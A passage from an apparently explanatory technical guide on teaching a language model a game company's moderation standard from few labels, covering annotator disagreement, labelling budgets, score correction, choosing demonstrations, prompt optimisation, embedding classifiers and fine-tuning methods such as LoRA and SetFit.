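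| Message | Moderator A | Moderator B | Moderator C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hint about a hiding place | Disruptive | Disruptive | Acceptable | Disruptive |
| Sarcastic praise for a mistake | Disruptive | Acceptable | Disruptive | Disruptive |
| Repeated begging for items | Acceptable | Disruptive | Disruptive | Disruptive |

Each moderator would flag two of the three kinds, but the majority vote flags all three. The merged standard is stricter than any one moderator's, but it is still consistent, so a model could learn it.

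Changing the panel from message to message can also make labels inconsistent. If 60% of a large group of moderators would flag hints and three of them, chosen at random, vote on each message, the majority will flag a hint about 65% of the time. Two identical hints can then get different labels, and no rule based on the text could predict both. Voting slightly reduces the inconsistency here, since with one randomly chosen moderator per message, hints would get the "disruptive" label 60% of the time. One person labelling everything would probably be more consistent than either, but the labels would record only that person's view.

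Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, suspected that merging annotators' labels was one reason models made so little use of demonstrations about emotions and moral values. They took two datasets that record each annotator's labels and gave six models the same texts in the same order, varying only whether the labels came from one of 11 individual annotators or from the merged votes.

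With 45 demonstrations, the models generally reproduced individual annotators' labels better than the merged ones. The merged labels ranked at the 22nd percentile on average when compared with the individual annotators on how well the models reproduced them. The models also tended to do better on annotators with unusual views than on those close to the majority. The researchers correlated each annotator's similarity to the merged labels with the model's score for that annotator and with its improvement over random labels. Of the 24 correlations, 17 were negative, six of them significantly, and only one was significantly positive. When the demonstrations included written reasoning, the trends went in both directions.

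Chochlakis and colleagues conclude from this that merging creates artefacts which cause models to ignore the labels as noise, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Each correlation involves only five or six people, and the test sets had at most 100 texts. Merged labels may also differ from an individual's in ways other than consistency. For example, a majority vote can remove labels that only one person gave, which leaves fewer labels per text and could lower the scores by itself. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also report that a large gap to Demux, the small model trained on the task, remained even without merging.

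A more direct test would compare prompts that mix two annotators' labels with prompts that use only one annotator's labels, while keeping the frequency of each label the same. If inconsistency is the problem, the mixed prompts should do worse than those from either annotator alone.

Another result comes closer to showing that consistency helps. One annotator in the moral values dataset applied the label "authority" whenever a text mentioned an authority figure. Correct demonstrations from this person raised F1 for "authority" in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The researchers chose "equality" for comparison because they saw no such pattern in it. But F1 for "equality" also rose in nine of the 12 combinations, which weakens the contrast.

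### Disagreement as noise or as information

Annotation projects have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise. They assume that each text has one correct label, that annotators sometimes get it wrong, and that a majority vote or an expert's decision recovers it. This suits a game company that has to enforce one rule, because a player either gets a penalty or doesn't.

The opposing view is that much disagreement carries information about the text or the annotators. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, cite studies in which most disagreement came from causes such as ambiguity and missing context, and only a minority from carelessness. A single label hides this information. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* illustrates how two comments can have the same majority label even though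 annotators leaned much more clearly towards "toxic" for one of them. *Who and What?* (2026) takes a perspectivist approach, which favours keeping several people's labels for each text, but concedes that collecting them can be a problem for research groups with little money.

Which view fits depends largely on whether anyone has the authority to settle the question. The company can settle what its rule means because it wrote the rule and can amend it, but nobody can rule that a reader was wrong to find a comment sad. If the company's moderators disagree about hints, their disagreement is useful because it reveals a gap in the rule. The company should then decide whether hints count and write the answer down, since a model that accurately predicted that 60% of moderators would flag a comment would only reproduce the gap.

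If disagreement among annotators carries information, a model should be able to predict it. Ni and colleagues asked models to estimate what share of annotators would give a text a certain label. The five datasets covered hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. To see whether examples help, they compared prompts with and without five demonstrations in 75 settings, combining the five datasets, five model sizes and three approaches to reasoning. Annotators had agreed on four of the demonstration texts and disagreed on the fifth.

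The table shows how often the demonstrations made the model better at picking out texts the annotators disagreed on, and how often they brought its estimate closer to the actual share.

| Dataset | Better at finding disputed texts | Closer to the actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 80% of settings | 80% |
| Positive emotions | 53% | 60% |
| Negative emotions | 53% | 53% |
| Ambiguous emotions | 13% | 13% |
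| Chatbot helpfulness | 27% | 0% |
| All 75 settings | 45% | 41% |

Demonstrations had a slightly negative effect on average, with a clear gain on hate speech and clear losses on two other datasets. The text of the study names positive emotions as one of the losses, but its figures point to ambiguous emotions instead. The changes were modest. For models that answered without reasoning, the average error in the estimated share fell from 22.9 to 20.5 percentage points on hate speech and rose from 25.4 to 29.1 on chatbot helpfulness. Ni and colleagues could not explain why demonstrations helped on some datasets and not others. The study had no shuffled-label control, so it is also unclear whether the gains on hate speech came from the pairing of texts and labels.

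Models trained to reason at length on problems with a single correct answer did worse than ordinary chat models at predicting disagreement on the most disputed texts. The researchers read a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model gave different estimates. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's answer relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's answer took account of people's different backgrounds. That assumption makes disagreement harder to predict, but a company that wants its written rule applied might prefer it.

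### How to spend 100 labels

If the company can pay for 100 more labels, it could label 100 messages once each or fewer messages several times. When disagreement is noise, labelling more messages is usually better. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that a team comparing the accuracy of two binary classifiers should collect one label each for as many texts as possible.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each moderator is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent. If each label is correct with probability q, wrong labels shrink the measured difference between two classifiers by a factor of 2q − 1. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of texts n, so the strength of the comparison is proportional to:

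(2q − 1) × √n

For 100 messages with one label each, this gives 0.70 × 10 = 7.0. For 33 messages with three votes each, the majority is right 93.9% of the time, which gives 0.88 × 5.7 = 5.0. Voting makes each label more accurate, but not by enough to make up for having fewer messages.

The same holds if the company wants examples to teach a model. It can expect 85 correct and 15 wrong labels from single labelling, compared with 31 correct and two wrong from voting. If each wrong label cancels a correct one, as in the Bayesian calculation for hints and hiding places, single labelling leaves a net 70 correct labels and voting leaves 29. Clean labels matter more, though, when a prompt has room for only a few demonstrations.

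In experiments on real data, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability (2024)* also found that studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable results than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

Treating disagreement as information requires more than one label per text, because a single label can't show how a group would divide. Even ten labels give only a rough idea. If 60% of all moderators would flag a message, the share in a random group of ten typically misses that figure by about 15 percentage points. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of labels that would make comparisons between models reproducible while taking disagreement into account. A total of 1,000 or fewer was enough for every dataset on at least one measure, but the smallest totals almost always required more than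 ten annotators per text. At that rate, the company's 100 labels would cover at most nine messages.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling (2026)* found that the best number of raters per text on a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across texts.

Even when disagreement between annotators matters, it can be better to label more texts than to collect more labels per text. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting (2026)* tested how well a model could predict a whole panel's labels after seeing some of them. On three datasets, the second extra label on a text reduced the prediction error about a third as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed labelling budget over many texts worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. A model that can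 learn from similar texts may not need a full panel's labels for each one.

The company wants one rule applied, so it should use most of its 100 labels on new messages. It should assign these to moderators at random and record who labelled what, so that one moderator's views aren't mistaken for a pattern in one type of message. It should also repeat a few labels. For example, it could label 80 messages and send ten of them to two further moderators, which uses all 100 labels. If moderators split on 30% of messages, ten repeats have a 97% chance of revealing at least one split. If they split on 5%, the chance is about 40%.

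The ten should be chosen at random if the company wants to know how often its moderators disagree, but it would learn more about its unwritten conventions from borderline messages, such as hints. Relabelling only the messages where the model disagrees with the existing label is an efficient way to clean demonstrations, because those labels are the most likely to be wrong, but it distorts a test set. Every correction would move a label towards the model's answer, while errors the model shares with the moderators would remain, so the model's accuracy would look higher than it is.

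## Using a few labels without retraining the model

The company can use its labelled messages without changing the model's weights. It can use them to correct the model's scores, put them in the prompt, turn them into a written rule, or train a small classifier on the model's internal representation of each message. These methods differ in how much of the company's standard they can convey.

### Correcting the score

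The simplest method adjusts the score that the model gives each message. The score here is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P(disruptive) / P(acceptable)). It is zero when the model finds both labels equally likely and positive when it leans towards "disruptive". The corrected probability of "disruptive" is:

p = sigmoid(a + b × score), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With a = 0 and b = 1, this is the model's own probability. Lowering a makes every message less likely to be flagged, and setting b below 1 makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. The company picks the values of a and b that make its moderators' labels most probable.

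In the following invented example, the moderators marked two of five messages as disruptive, a base rate of 40%.

| Message | Moderators' label | Score | p with a = 0 | p with a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at a teammate | Disruptive | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Swearing at nobody in particular | Acceptable | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Friendly mockery | Acceptable | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary tactical remark | Acceptable | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
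| Hint about a hiding place | Disruptive | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Average | 40% disruptive | | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Changing only a brings the average probability down from 56% to the true base rate. It also corrects two labels, because the swearing and the mockery fall below 50%. But, as with calibration on an empty input, the order stays the same, so any threshold low enough to catch the hint would flag all five messages. Changing b wouldn't help either, because a positive b keeps the order and a negative b would reverse it, putting the insult last.

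This kind of correction can therefore adjust for how strict the company is, but it can't teach the model that hints count as disruptive. The correction also depends on where the labelled messages came from. If 40% of them are disruptive but only 5% of ordinary chat is, the company should lower a by a further 2.5, the difference between the log-odds of 40% and 5%. This assumes that each label covers the same kinds of message in the labelled set as in ordinary chat.

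In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) tested a similar correction on 17 classification tasks with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The correction improved the model's answers on several tasks. On others, the threshold was already about right, so there was little to gain. With 100 labels, the corrected model was still less accurate on average than GPT-4 with none.

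### Choosing demonstrations

Demonstrations can change the order of texts as well as the threshold. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) measured both effects in models that graded how difficult texts were to read. One example per level raised the rank correlation with the correct levels from 0.603 to 0.646, averaged over four collections. More examples didn't raise this average further, but the share of texts given exactly the right level kept growing. The later examples seem to have shown the models where one level ends and the next begins, much as a change in *a* would. With more examples, the ordering kept improving on the collection with the shortest texts but got steadily worse on the one with the longest.

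What demonstrations can teach also depends on how the team chooses them.

| Choice | Procedure | What it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw from the labelled texts by lot | The usual mix of texts and labels |
| Similar | For each new text, find the labelled texts closest to it in meaning | How annotators treated the nearest precedents |
| Diverse | Sort the texts into clusters and take one from each | The range of cases |
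| Uncertain | Take the texts that the model finds hardest to predict | Unusual or borderline cases |
| Wrong zero-shot | Take the texts that the model mislabels without demonstrations | Where the standard departs from the prior |

In 2023, Margatina, Schick and colleagues compared four ways of choosing demonstrations, the labelled examples placed in a prompt, in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*. They chose demonstrations at random or by one of three criteria from active learning, the practice of choosing which texts are most worth labelling. These criteria were similarity to the test input, diversity, and the model's uncertainty about the example. They tested 15 models of up to 30 billion parameters on 24 tasks, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Similar demonstrations did best, diverse ones usually came second, and uncertain ones did worst.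 With similar demonstrations, a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters classified texts better on average than a model of 20 billion parameters with random ones. Replacing the labels with random ones removed much of the benefit of similar demonstrations on nearly every dataset they checked, so the benefit depended on pairing each text with its correct label.

The models are very old now, and two features of the study limit what a small team can learn from it. Every new text has its own nearest neighbours, so choosing demonstrations by similarity requires a large set of labelled texts and can't help the company decide which 50 messages to label. The study also measured uncertainty by how improbable a text's wording was under the model, and a message full of typing errors can be improbable even when its label is obvious. The poor result for uncertain demonstrations is therefore weak evidence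 about messages whose label is in doubt.

### Demonstrations that the model gets wrong

The most informative demonstrations are texts that the model mislabels, because only these favour the company's rule over the model's prior in the Bayesian calculation for hiding places.

Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, built a selection method on this idea. For each new text, they found similar labelled texts and the two labels that the model rated most likely. They then applied three filters, keeping a labelled text as a demonstration only if its correct label was one of those two, the model had mislabelled it, and the model's wrong answer was the other of the two. Averaged over three tasks and two models, the first filter raised macro-F1 by 1.5 points compared with similarity alone, the second added 0.7 points and the third 0.4.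 The company's task has only two labels, so the first and third filters would exclude nothing. That would leave only the modest gain from the second filter, which the researchers measured with thousands of labelled texts to choose from.

Correct labels are most useful to a model when they contradict its answer, but labels that contradict its answer are also much more likely to be wrong. Nahum and colleagues found that 6% to 21% of all the labels in their four datasets were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different answer, over two thirds of the original labels were wrong.

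Suppose again that four of the company's 10 disagreements are moderators' errors. The other six are genuine corrections. Ten messages drawn at random from the 50 would contain, on average, 1.2 corrections and 0.8 errors. If each error cancels one correction, the disagreements provide a net two corrections, compared with 0.4 for the random sample. Using the disagreements would do harm if most of the disputed labels were wrong, as in the worst of the four datasets. Having a second moderator check the 10 messages would remove most of this risk.

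When there are two labels, a prompt that contains only the model's mistakes fits a complete label swap just as well as it fits the company's rule, because every label in it is the opposite of what the model would have said. Ordinary insults labelled "disruptive" rule out the swap, although they give the model no information about hints. The company should therefore mix the model's mistakes with clear cases.

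Several experiments support mixing hard demonstrations with other kinds. *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) found that performance improved when some demonstrations were replaced with texts on which the model was confidently wrong, but choosing all of them that way reduced performance on all but one group of tasks. In *MarginSel*, Ambati, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every plausible label for a text, then chose demonstrations that had the same list as the text to be labelled. With Mistral-7B and 10 demonstrations on medical abstracts, F1 was 54.6 for random demonstrations, 60.0 for similar texts and 58.6 for the hard texts chosen by matching lists. Combining hard and similar texts in a ratio of nine to one gave an F1 of 61.8.

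Zhao and Yu (2026), in *The Value of Being Wrong*, found out why examples that a model gets wrong are useful as demonstrations, using models that identify birds in photographs. They divided the labelled photographs into those that a model had identified correctly and those it had misidentified. For species with at least four photographs in both groups, correctly identified photographs gave 92.4% accuracy when used as demonstrations, and misidentified ones gave 83.3%. But the model had misidentified every photograph of 77 of the 200 species, so only the misidentified group contained examples of them. The misidentified photographs were valuable because they covered species the model had failed to identify, not because they were difficult.

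The choice of mistakes in the prompt also matters. Zhao and Yu first collected the model's answer without demonstrations, then looked for earlier cases where a similar answer had been wrong. On a set of general questions about images, similar demonstrations alone gave 43.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 42.9% when they added random mistakes and 47.8% when they added the matched mistakes. If the model called a message acceptable, the company would prompt it again with that message and some of the six it had wrongly accepted before.

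Correctly labelled demonstrations can still lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with 32 film-review demonstrations and replaced some with correctly labelled negated versions, such as a sentence saying that one *can't* call the film wonderful, labelled negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across model families, sometimes below the zero-shot level. Similarly, a prompt full of sly hints could make a model too likely to mistake ordinary chat for hints.

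Newer selection methods test how a demonstration changes the model's answers. In *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) call one example sufficient for another if adding the first to the prompt corrects the model's wrong answer to the second. By dropping examples that others made redundant, they cut the candidate pool by over 20% without losing performance. The company could apply the same test to its 10 disagreements with only 90 prompts, one for each ordered pair. If three messages each help the model label the other two correctly, they probably share a pattern, such as revealing a position. A message that neither helps nor benefits from any other may be mislabelled or the only example of its kind.

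In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict whether a randomly drawn set of demonstrations would work for a given text. Their method was up to 3.4% more accurate than earlier trained selectors on five classification datasets. It learns from many trial runs on labelled texts, so it is a poor fit for a team with only 50.

### How many demonstrations to use

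With short prompts, the best number of examples varies too much for any rule of thumb to be reliable. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), which used language models to judge texts on five datasets, results mostly changed little beyond three to five examples. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found that 10 or 15 examples usually worked best for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In Dwivedi and Soni's news-topic experiments, the best number ranged from zero to eight, and Llama 4 Scout did worse with any examples than with none.

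Models that reason before answering may benefit less from demonstrations. In the readability study, the first example per level raised the rank correlation by 0.080 when models answered directly but by only 0.016 in models with built-in reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would turn out better. Three demonstrations changed its accuracy by less than one point at every level of reasoning effort, and lowered it at two of the three levels. However, every question used the same three examples, and three examples can hardly convey what makes research succeed.

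Prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations became practical in 2024, when models could read much longer texts. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) reported large gains on a wide range of tasks. They also found that many demonstrations could override preferences from earlier training, so the plateau that Kossen and colleagues saw with swapped labels may not be permanent.

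Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured the effect of adding demonstrations on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. For a version of Llama 2 that could read 80,000 tokens, going from 10 to 1,000 random demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. The choice and order of the demonstrations mattered less as their number grew. On a dataset of bank customers' questions, choosing demonstrations similar to the question being classified, instead of random ones, raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration and 4.9 points with 1,500. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. However, grouping the demonstrations by label did more harm as their number grew, and lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a prompt with 1,169 demonstrations.

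Bertsch and colleagues also stopped distant demonstrations from influencing one another inside the model, so that only the new text could draw on all of them, and accuracy hardly fell. This suggests that the model mostly looks up relevant demonstrations rather than combining them all into a general rule. If so, a long prompt will help the model recognise a hint about a hiding place when the prompt contains similar hints, but will help much less with a kind of sabotage that nobody has labelled.

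The gains level off sooner when there are fewer labels to tell apart. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, most models gained little beyond 16 to 32 demonstrations when there were two labels. With more labels, accuracy was still rising at 128. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the bank questions, which have 77 labels. The gains levelled off at 50 to 70 random demonstrations per label, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 in total. But in the paper's comparison of selection methods, the best result came from only 77 demonstrations, chosen for their similarity to each question.

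Stronger models also level off earlier. Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on a dataset with 151 labels, and both soon stopped improving. Part of their gain was a prompt artefact: they gave fewer answers that weren't on the list of labels. None of these studies of long prompts ran a shuffled-label control across its full range of prompt lengths, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gain came from the correct pairing of examples and labels.

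Evidence is mixed on whether the choice of demonstrations still matters in long prompts. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found no significant benefit from elaborate selection over random choice across 18 datasets. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) consistently beat random choice with two Gemini models by combining selection methods in one prompt. Most of the demonstrations stayed the same for every text, so the model could process them once and reuse the result, which cut costs by up to a factor of 10. The two findings are compatible if selection still helps in long prompts, but only slightly.

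Selection therefore matters less for the company than it first appears. Fifty chat messages take up very little space in a prompt, so the company could include all of them, with the labels in mixed order. It could then repeat or add only the few that bear on sabotage. Messages in the prompt can't also be used for a fair test, so the company will need others for that.

### Turning labels into a written rule

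A single written rule, such as "hints about a teammate's position count as disruptive", can replace many demonstrations and applies to hints unlike any in the dataset. To find such rules, the company can run the model without demonstrations, collect the cases where it disagrees with the moderators, and ask a strong model to propose a rule that explains the moderators' labels. A moderator then accepts, corrects or rejects the proposal. People can read written rules and spot a bad one, but these rules are less suited to standards that moderators apply consistently and can't describe.

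Extracting a lesson from examples has worked in mathematics. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models worked solutions to similar problems, and accuracy fell, partly because the models copied steps that didn't apply. They then had the models compare the solved problem with the new one, write down which techniques carried over, and solve the new problem without seeing the old solution. GPT-4.1's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 34% to 48%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems, and none of the problems depends on a rule specific to one dataset.

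Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that the reasoning model Qwen3-14B solved 73.1% of geometry problems with 128 worked solutions in the prompt, compared with 66.2% with 16. They did not test a prompt without worked solutions, so this does not refute the finding that worked solutions do harm. They also found that choosing the most similar problems made results worse, and Wang, Liang and colleagues had chosen theirs by similarity. On ordinary classification, by contrast, similar demonstrations helped. Methods that work for plain labels may therefore not work when a company adds written reasons to its labels.

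Automatic prompt optimisers take over the search for better wording. DSPy, a programming framework that began at Stanford University, lets a developer specify a task and a way of scoring answers, and then tries out instructions and demonstrations to raise the score. GEPA, an optimiser published in 2025 and available in DSPy, rewrites the instruction in a loop. If the company set aside 30 messages for feedback and 20 for comparing prompts, the loop would run roughly as follows:

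1. Score the starting prompt on the 20 comparison messages and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, favouring those that do best on at least some messages, even if their average is lower.
3. Run it on a few feedback messages, typically three.
4. Give a language model the prompt, the answers, the correct labels and any comments from moderators, and have it rewrite the instruction.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few messages, and discard it unless it does better.
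6. Score a surviving prompt on the 20 comparison messages and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the best average.

Keeping prompts that excel on only some messages prevents the search from settling on one prompt too early. One prompt might handle hints well and another swearing, and later rewrites can build on either. In its developers' tests, GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning, which trains the model's weights by trial and error, while using far fewer trial runs. The tasks included answering questions that require several searches, where a failed attempt leaves a detailed record of what went wrong. The label "disruptive" alone gives the rewriting model much less information, so moderators' comments are worth adding.

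Small datasets cause problems at several points in this loop. If the model disagrees with the moderators on six of the 30 feedback messages, about half of all batches of three will contain no disagreement and give the rewriting model no information about the company's standard. When there is a disagreement, the moderator may have made a mistake, and the rewriting model can turn a mislabelled greeting into a rule against greetings. The comparison in step 6 is also unreliable, because a single answer changes the score by five points and the search can easily overfit 20 messages. For this reason, DSPy's guide has recommended 200 or more examples for MIPROv2, another of its optimisers.

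A revision that helps one model can also harm another, as Tai and Li found with manual changes. With 50 labels, the company would probably do better to use the loop for suggestions and let its moderators decide which ones match the rule.

### A small classifier on a frozen model

Some distinctions may be present inside the model without affecting its answers. A small classifier can find them by learning directly from the model's embedding of a text, the list of numbers that the network computes just before it chooses its answer. Buckmann and Hill put each text in a prompt with an instruction and a question, such as whether a tweet is ironic. They recorded the 4,096 numbers in the embedding and ignored the answer. They then used the labels to fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight:

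p = sigmoid(a₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆e₄₀₉₆)

Here e₁ to e₄₀₉₆ are the numbers in the embedding and a₁ to a₄₀₉₆ are their weights. A penalty on large weights makes the regression less likely to fit chance patterns in the labelled texts.

The model's own score is also a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fixed by its training. Buckmann and Hill therefore split the classifier into three parts: the original score, a correction of that score, and everything in the embedding that the score leaves out. Only the third part can rank one text above another with the same score. If one combination of the numbers tends to be high when a message reveals a position, the classifier can use it to move hints above harmless tactical remarks, which no choice of a and b could do.

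The table shows the classifier's accuracy on some of the 17 tasks as the number of labels grew, next to GPT-4's accuracy without labels.

| Task | 10 labels | 30 labels | 100 labels | 400 labels | GPT-4, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines | 86% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 72% |
| Irony in tweets | 70% | 78% | 82% | 86% | 73% |
| Hate speech in tweets | 59% | 63% | 68% | 72% | 69% |
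| Offensive tweets | 58% | 64% | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| Central bank policy stance | 46% | 53% | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 69% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 77% |

The averages are impressive for such a small model, whose own answers were only 62% accurate. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would be harder to match. The two tasks closest to moderation are among the slowest to improve. With 50 labels, the classifier would be about 65% accurate on them, compared with 50% for guessing.

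The clickbait result resembles the experiments with arbitrary codes, since 10 labels are only enough to identify a distinction that the model already makes. The central bank task is more like the company's, because its annotators followed a detailed guide that defined "hawkish" and "dovish" in eight different contexts. The classifier never matched GPT-4 on that task. A few dozen labels help a lot when the distinction is already prominent in the embedding, but much less when a codebook defines the categories in its own way.

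With so many numbers and so few labels, chance patterns are a serious risk. Buckmann and Hill calculate that, with seven texts in each group, between two and three of the 4,096 numbers would separate the groups perfectly by chance. The method works anyway because the numbers are strongly correlated. When the prompt included the instruction, 10 combinations of them typically accounted for 63% of the variation between texts, compared with 39% when it contained only the text. In two datasets they examined closely, prompts with little or no instruction lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points when labels were few. The classifier therefore also depends on the model's prior about the task, which the instruction makes more prominent.

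The classifier does discard the model's own answer, which is wasteful when that answer is good. With 10 labels, it beat Llama 2's answers on only nine of the 17 tasks. The company's model already agrees with the moderators on 80% of messages, and a classifier that started from nothing would need many labels just to get back to that level. It could instead keep the model's score in the formula and penalise only the additional weights:

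p = sigmoid(a + b × score + weighted sum of the embedding)

With few labels, the penalty would hold the weighted sum near zero, so the result would stay close to the corrected score. With more labels, the result could move away from that score where the evidence was strong enough. Commercial services rarely provide a large model's internal numbers, but the company could get the score from a large model and the embedding from a small open one. The small model should probably be one that generates text, since two dedicated embedding models averaged 73% and 75% with 100 labels, against 80% for Llama 2.

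Buckmann and Hill also compared the classifier with demonstrations on six tasks, giving both methods the same two, three or five labelled texts per class. Demonstrations were consistently better on two tasks, where they seemed to have stopped improving by five texts per class. The classifier was still improving on most tasks at 100 labels, and it does not lengthen the prompt.

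## Training on tens to thousands of labels

A classifier on frozen embeddings can use only the distinctions that the model already computes. Fine-tuning changes what the model computes by adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. A few labels, including any wrong ones, then have much more influence over the model.

### How training overrides a prior

A model's weights incline it to use a label word in its ordinary sense, so demonstrations have to counteract that tendency every time the model answers. Fine-tuning can weaken the tendency by changing the weights, and the model then applies the new standard even when the prompt contains no demonstrations.

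At each training step, the model reads a message and gives the moderators' label a probability p. The loss is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. An optimiser then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. With two labels, the push on the model's score for a message is proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives the label 95%, 1 − p is 0.05. If it gives only 5% to "disruptive" for a hint about a hiding place, 1 − p is 0.95, so the push is 19 times as strong. Fine-tuning therefore concentrates on the messages where the model and the moderators disagree, without anyone having to pick them out.

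If four of the company's 10 disagreements are the moderators' labelling errors, training pushes the model to fit those as strongly as the six real corrections. A network with billions of weights can eventually fit all 50 labels by memorising the odd ones, so a perfect score on those messages isn't evidence that it will label new ones correctly. Networks usually learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions, and *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to filter out bad labels. Stopping training early can help for the same reason. But the six messages about sabotage are each worded differently, so the model may treat them as exceptions too.

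### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which dates from 2021, makes it much cheaper to fine-tune a large model. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a layer whose weights form a matrix W, the adapted layer uses:

W + (α / r) × BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. QLoRA, a variant, saves memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits.

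LoRA restricts the kind of change training can make, but it doesn't prevent overfitting. Even with one such matrix, the company has over 2,600 adjustable numbers for each of its 50 labels.

### Learning from pairs

SetFit, introduced in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022), gets more training steps out of a small dataset by comparing texts in pairs. It first uses contrastive training to adjust a small sentence encoder so that texts with the same label get similar lists of numbers and texts with different labels get dissimilar ones. It then fits a logistic regression to the adjusted encoder's output for the original labelled texts.

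K labelled texts can form K(K − 1) / 2 different pairs, so 16 texts make 120. If eight texts have each label, 56 of the pairs have matching labels and 64 don't. The pairs let the encoder use each label many times, in comparison with different texts, but they add no information about the standard, because anyone who knows the 16 labels can work out which pairs match.

Pairing also raises the error rate. One wrong label among the 16 affects 15 of the 120 pairs, so an error rate of about 6% in the labels becomes 12.5% in the pairs. Four errors among the company's 50 labels would give the wrong target to 184 of its 1,225 pairs, or 15%. By default, SetFit draws 20 matching and 20 non-matching pairs per category at random, which spreads the errors out but doesn't remove them.

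SetFit did far better than ordinary fine-tuning when labels were very scarce. With eight labels per category, it scored an average of 62.3 over five datasets, while fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, an encoder three times the size, scored 43.0. With 64 labels per category, the gap narrowed, with SetFit scoring 75.3 and RoBERTa-large 69.7. SetFit's scores also varied much less from one training set to another. On a dataset of emotions with 64 labels per category, the standard deviation across ten random training sets was 1.3 points for SetFit and 17.2 for RoBERTa-large.

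On RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 training labels each, a larger version of SetFit averaged 71.3%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for people. Current language models would be much harder to beat than GPT-3. The method is also poorly suited to the company's rule, because "disruptive" covers both insults and polite hints, and pairing would pull together messages that share little except their label.

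### Training on prompts that contain demonstrations

Fine-tuning and demonstrations can work together. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, fine-tuned models on prompts that already contained labelled examples, and gave them examples again when testing them. With the company's messages, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Take the next labelled message and draw a few demonstrations at random from the messages that came before it.
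2. Ask the model for the new message's label and record whether it is right.
3. Draw fresh demonstrations and adjust the weights so that the correct labels, for the new message and for the demonstrations, become more probable. Do this between one and 15 times.
4. Move on to the next message, until none are left.

The second step also tests the model, because the model predicts each label before training on it and so can't have memorised the answer. All 50 messages still end up in the training set, whereas an ordinary validation set would hold some back. Statisticians call this prequential evaluation. Bornschein and colleagues used it to choose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of adjustments per example, trying 15 combinations and keeping the one with the best average score.

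The average tends to underestimate the final model's accuracy because it includes predictions from early in training. For the largest model, the average was 77.9%, while the finished model scored 81.8% on separate test examples. But picking the best of 15 averages makes the winner look slightly better than it is. The main results on reasoning tasks avoid that overstatement because they were measured on separate test examples.

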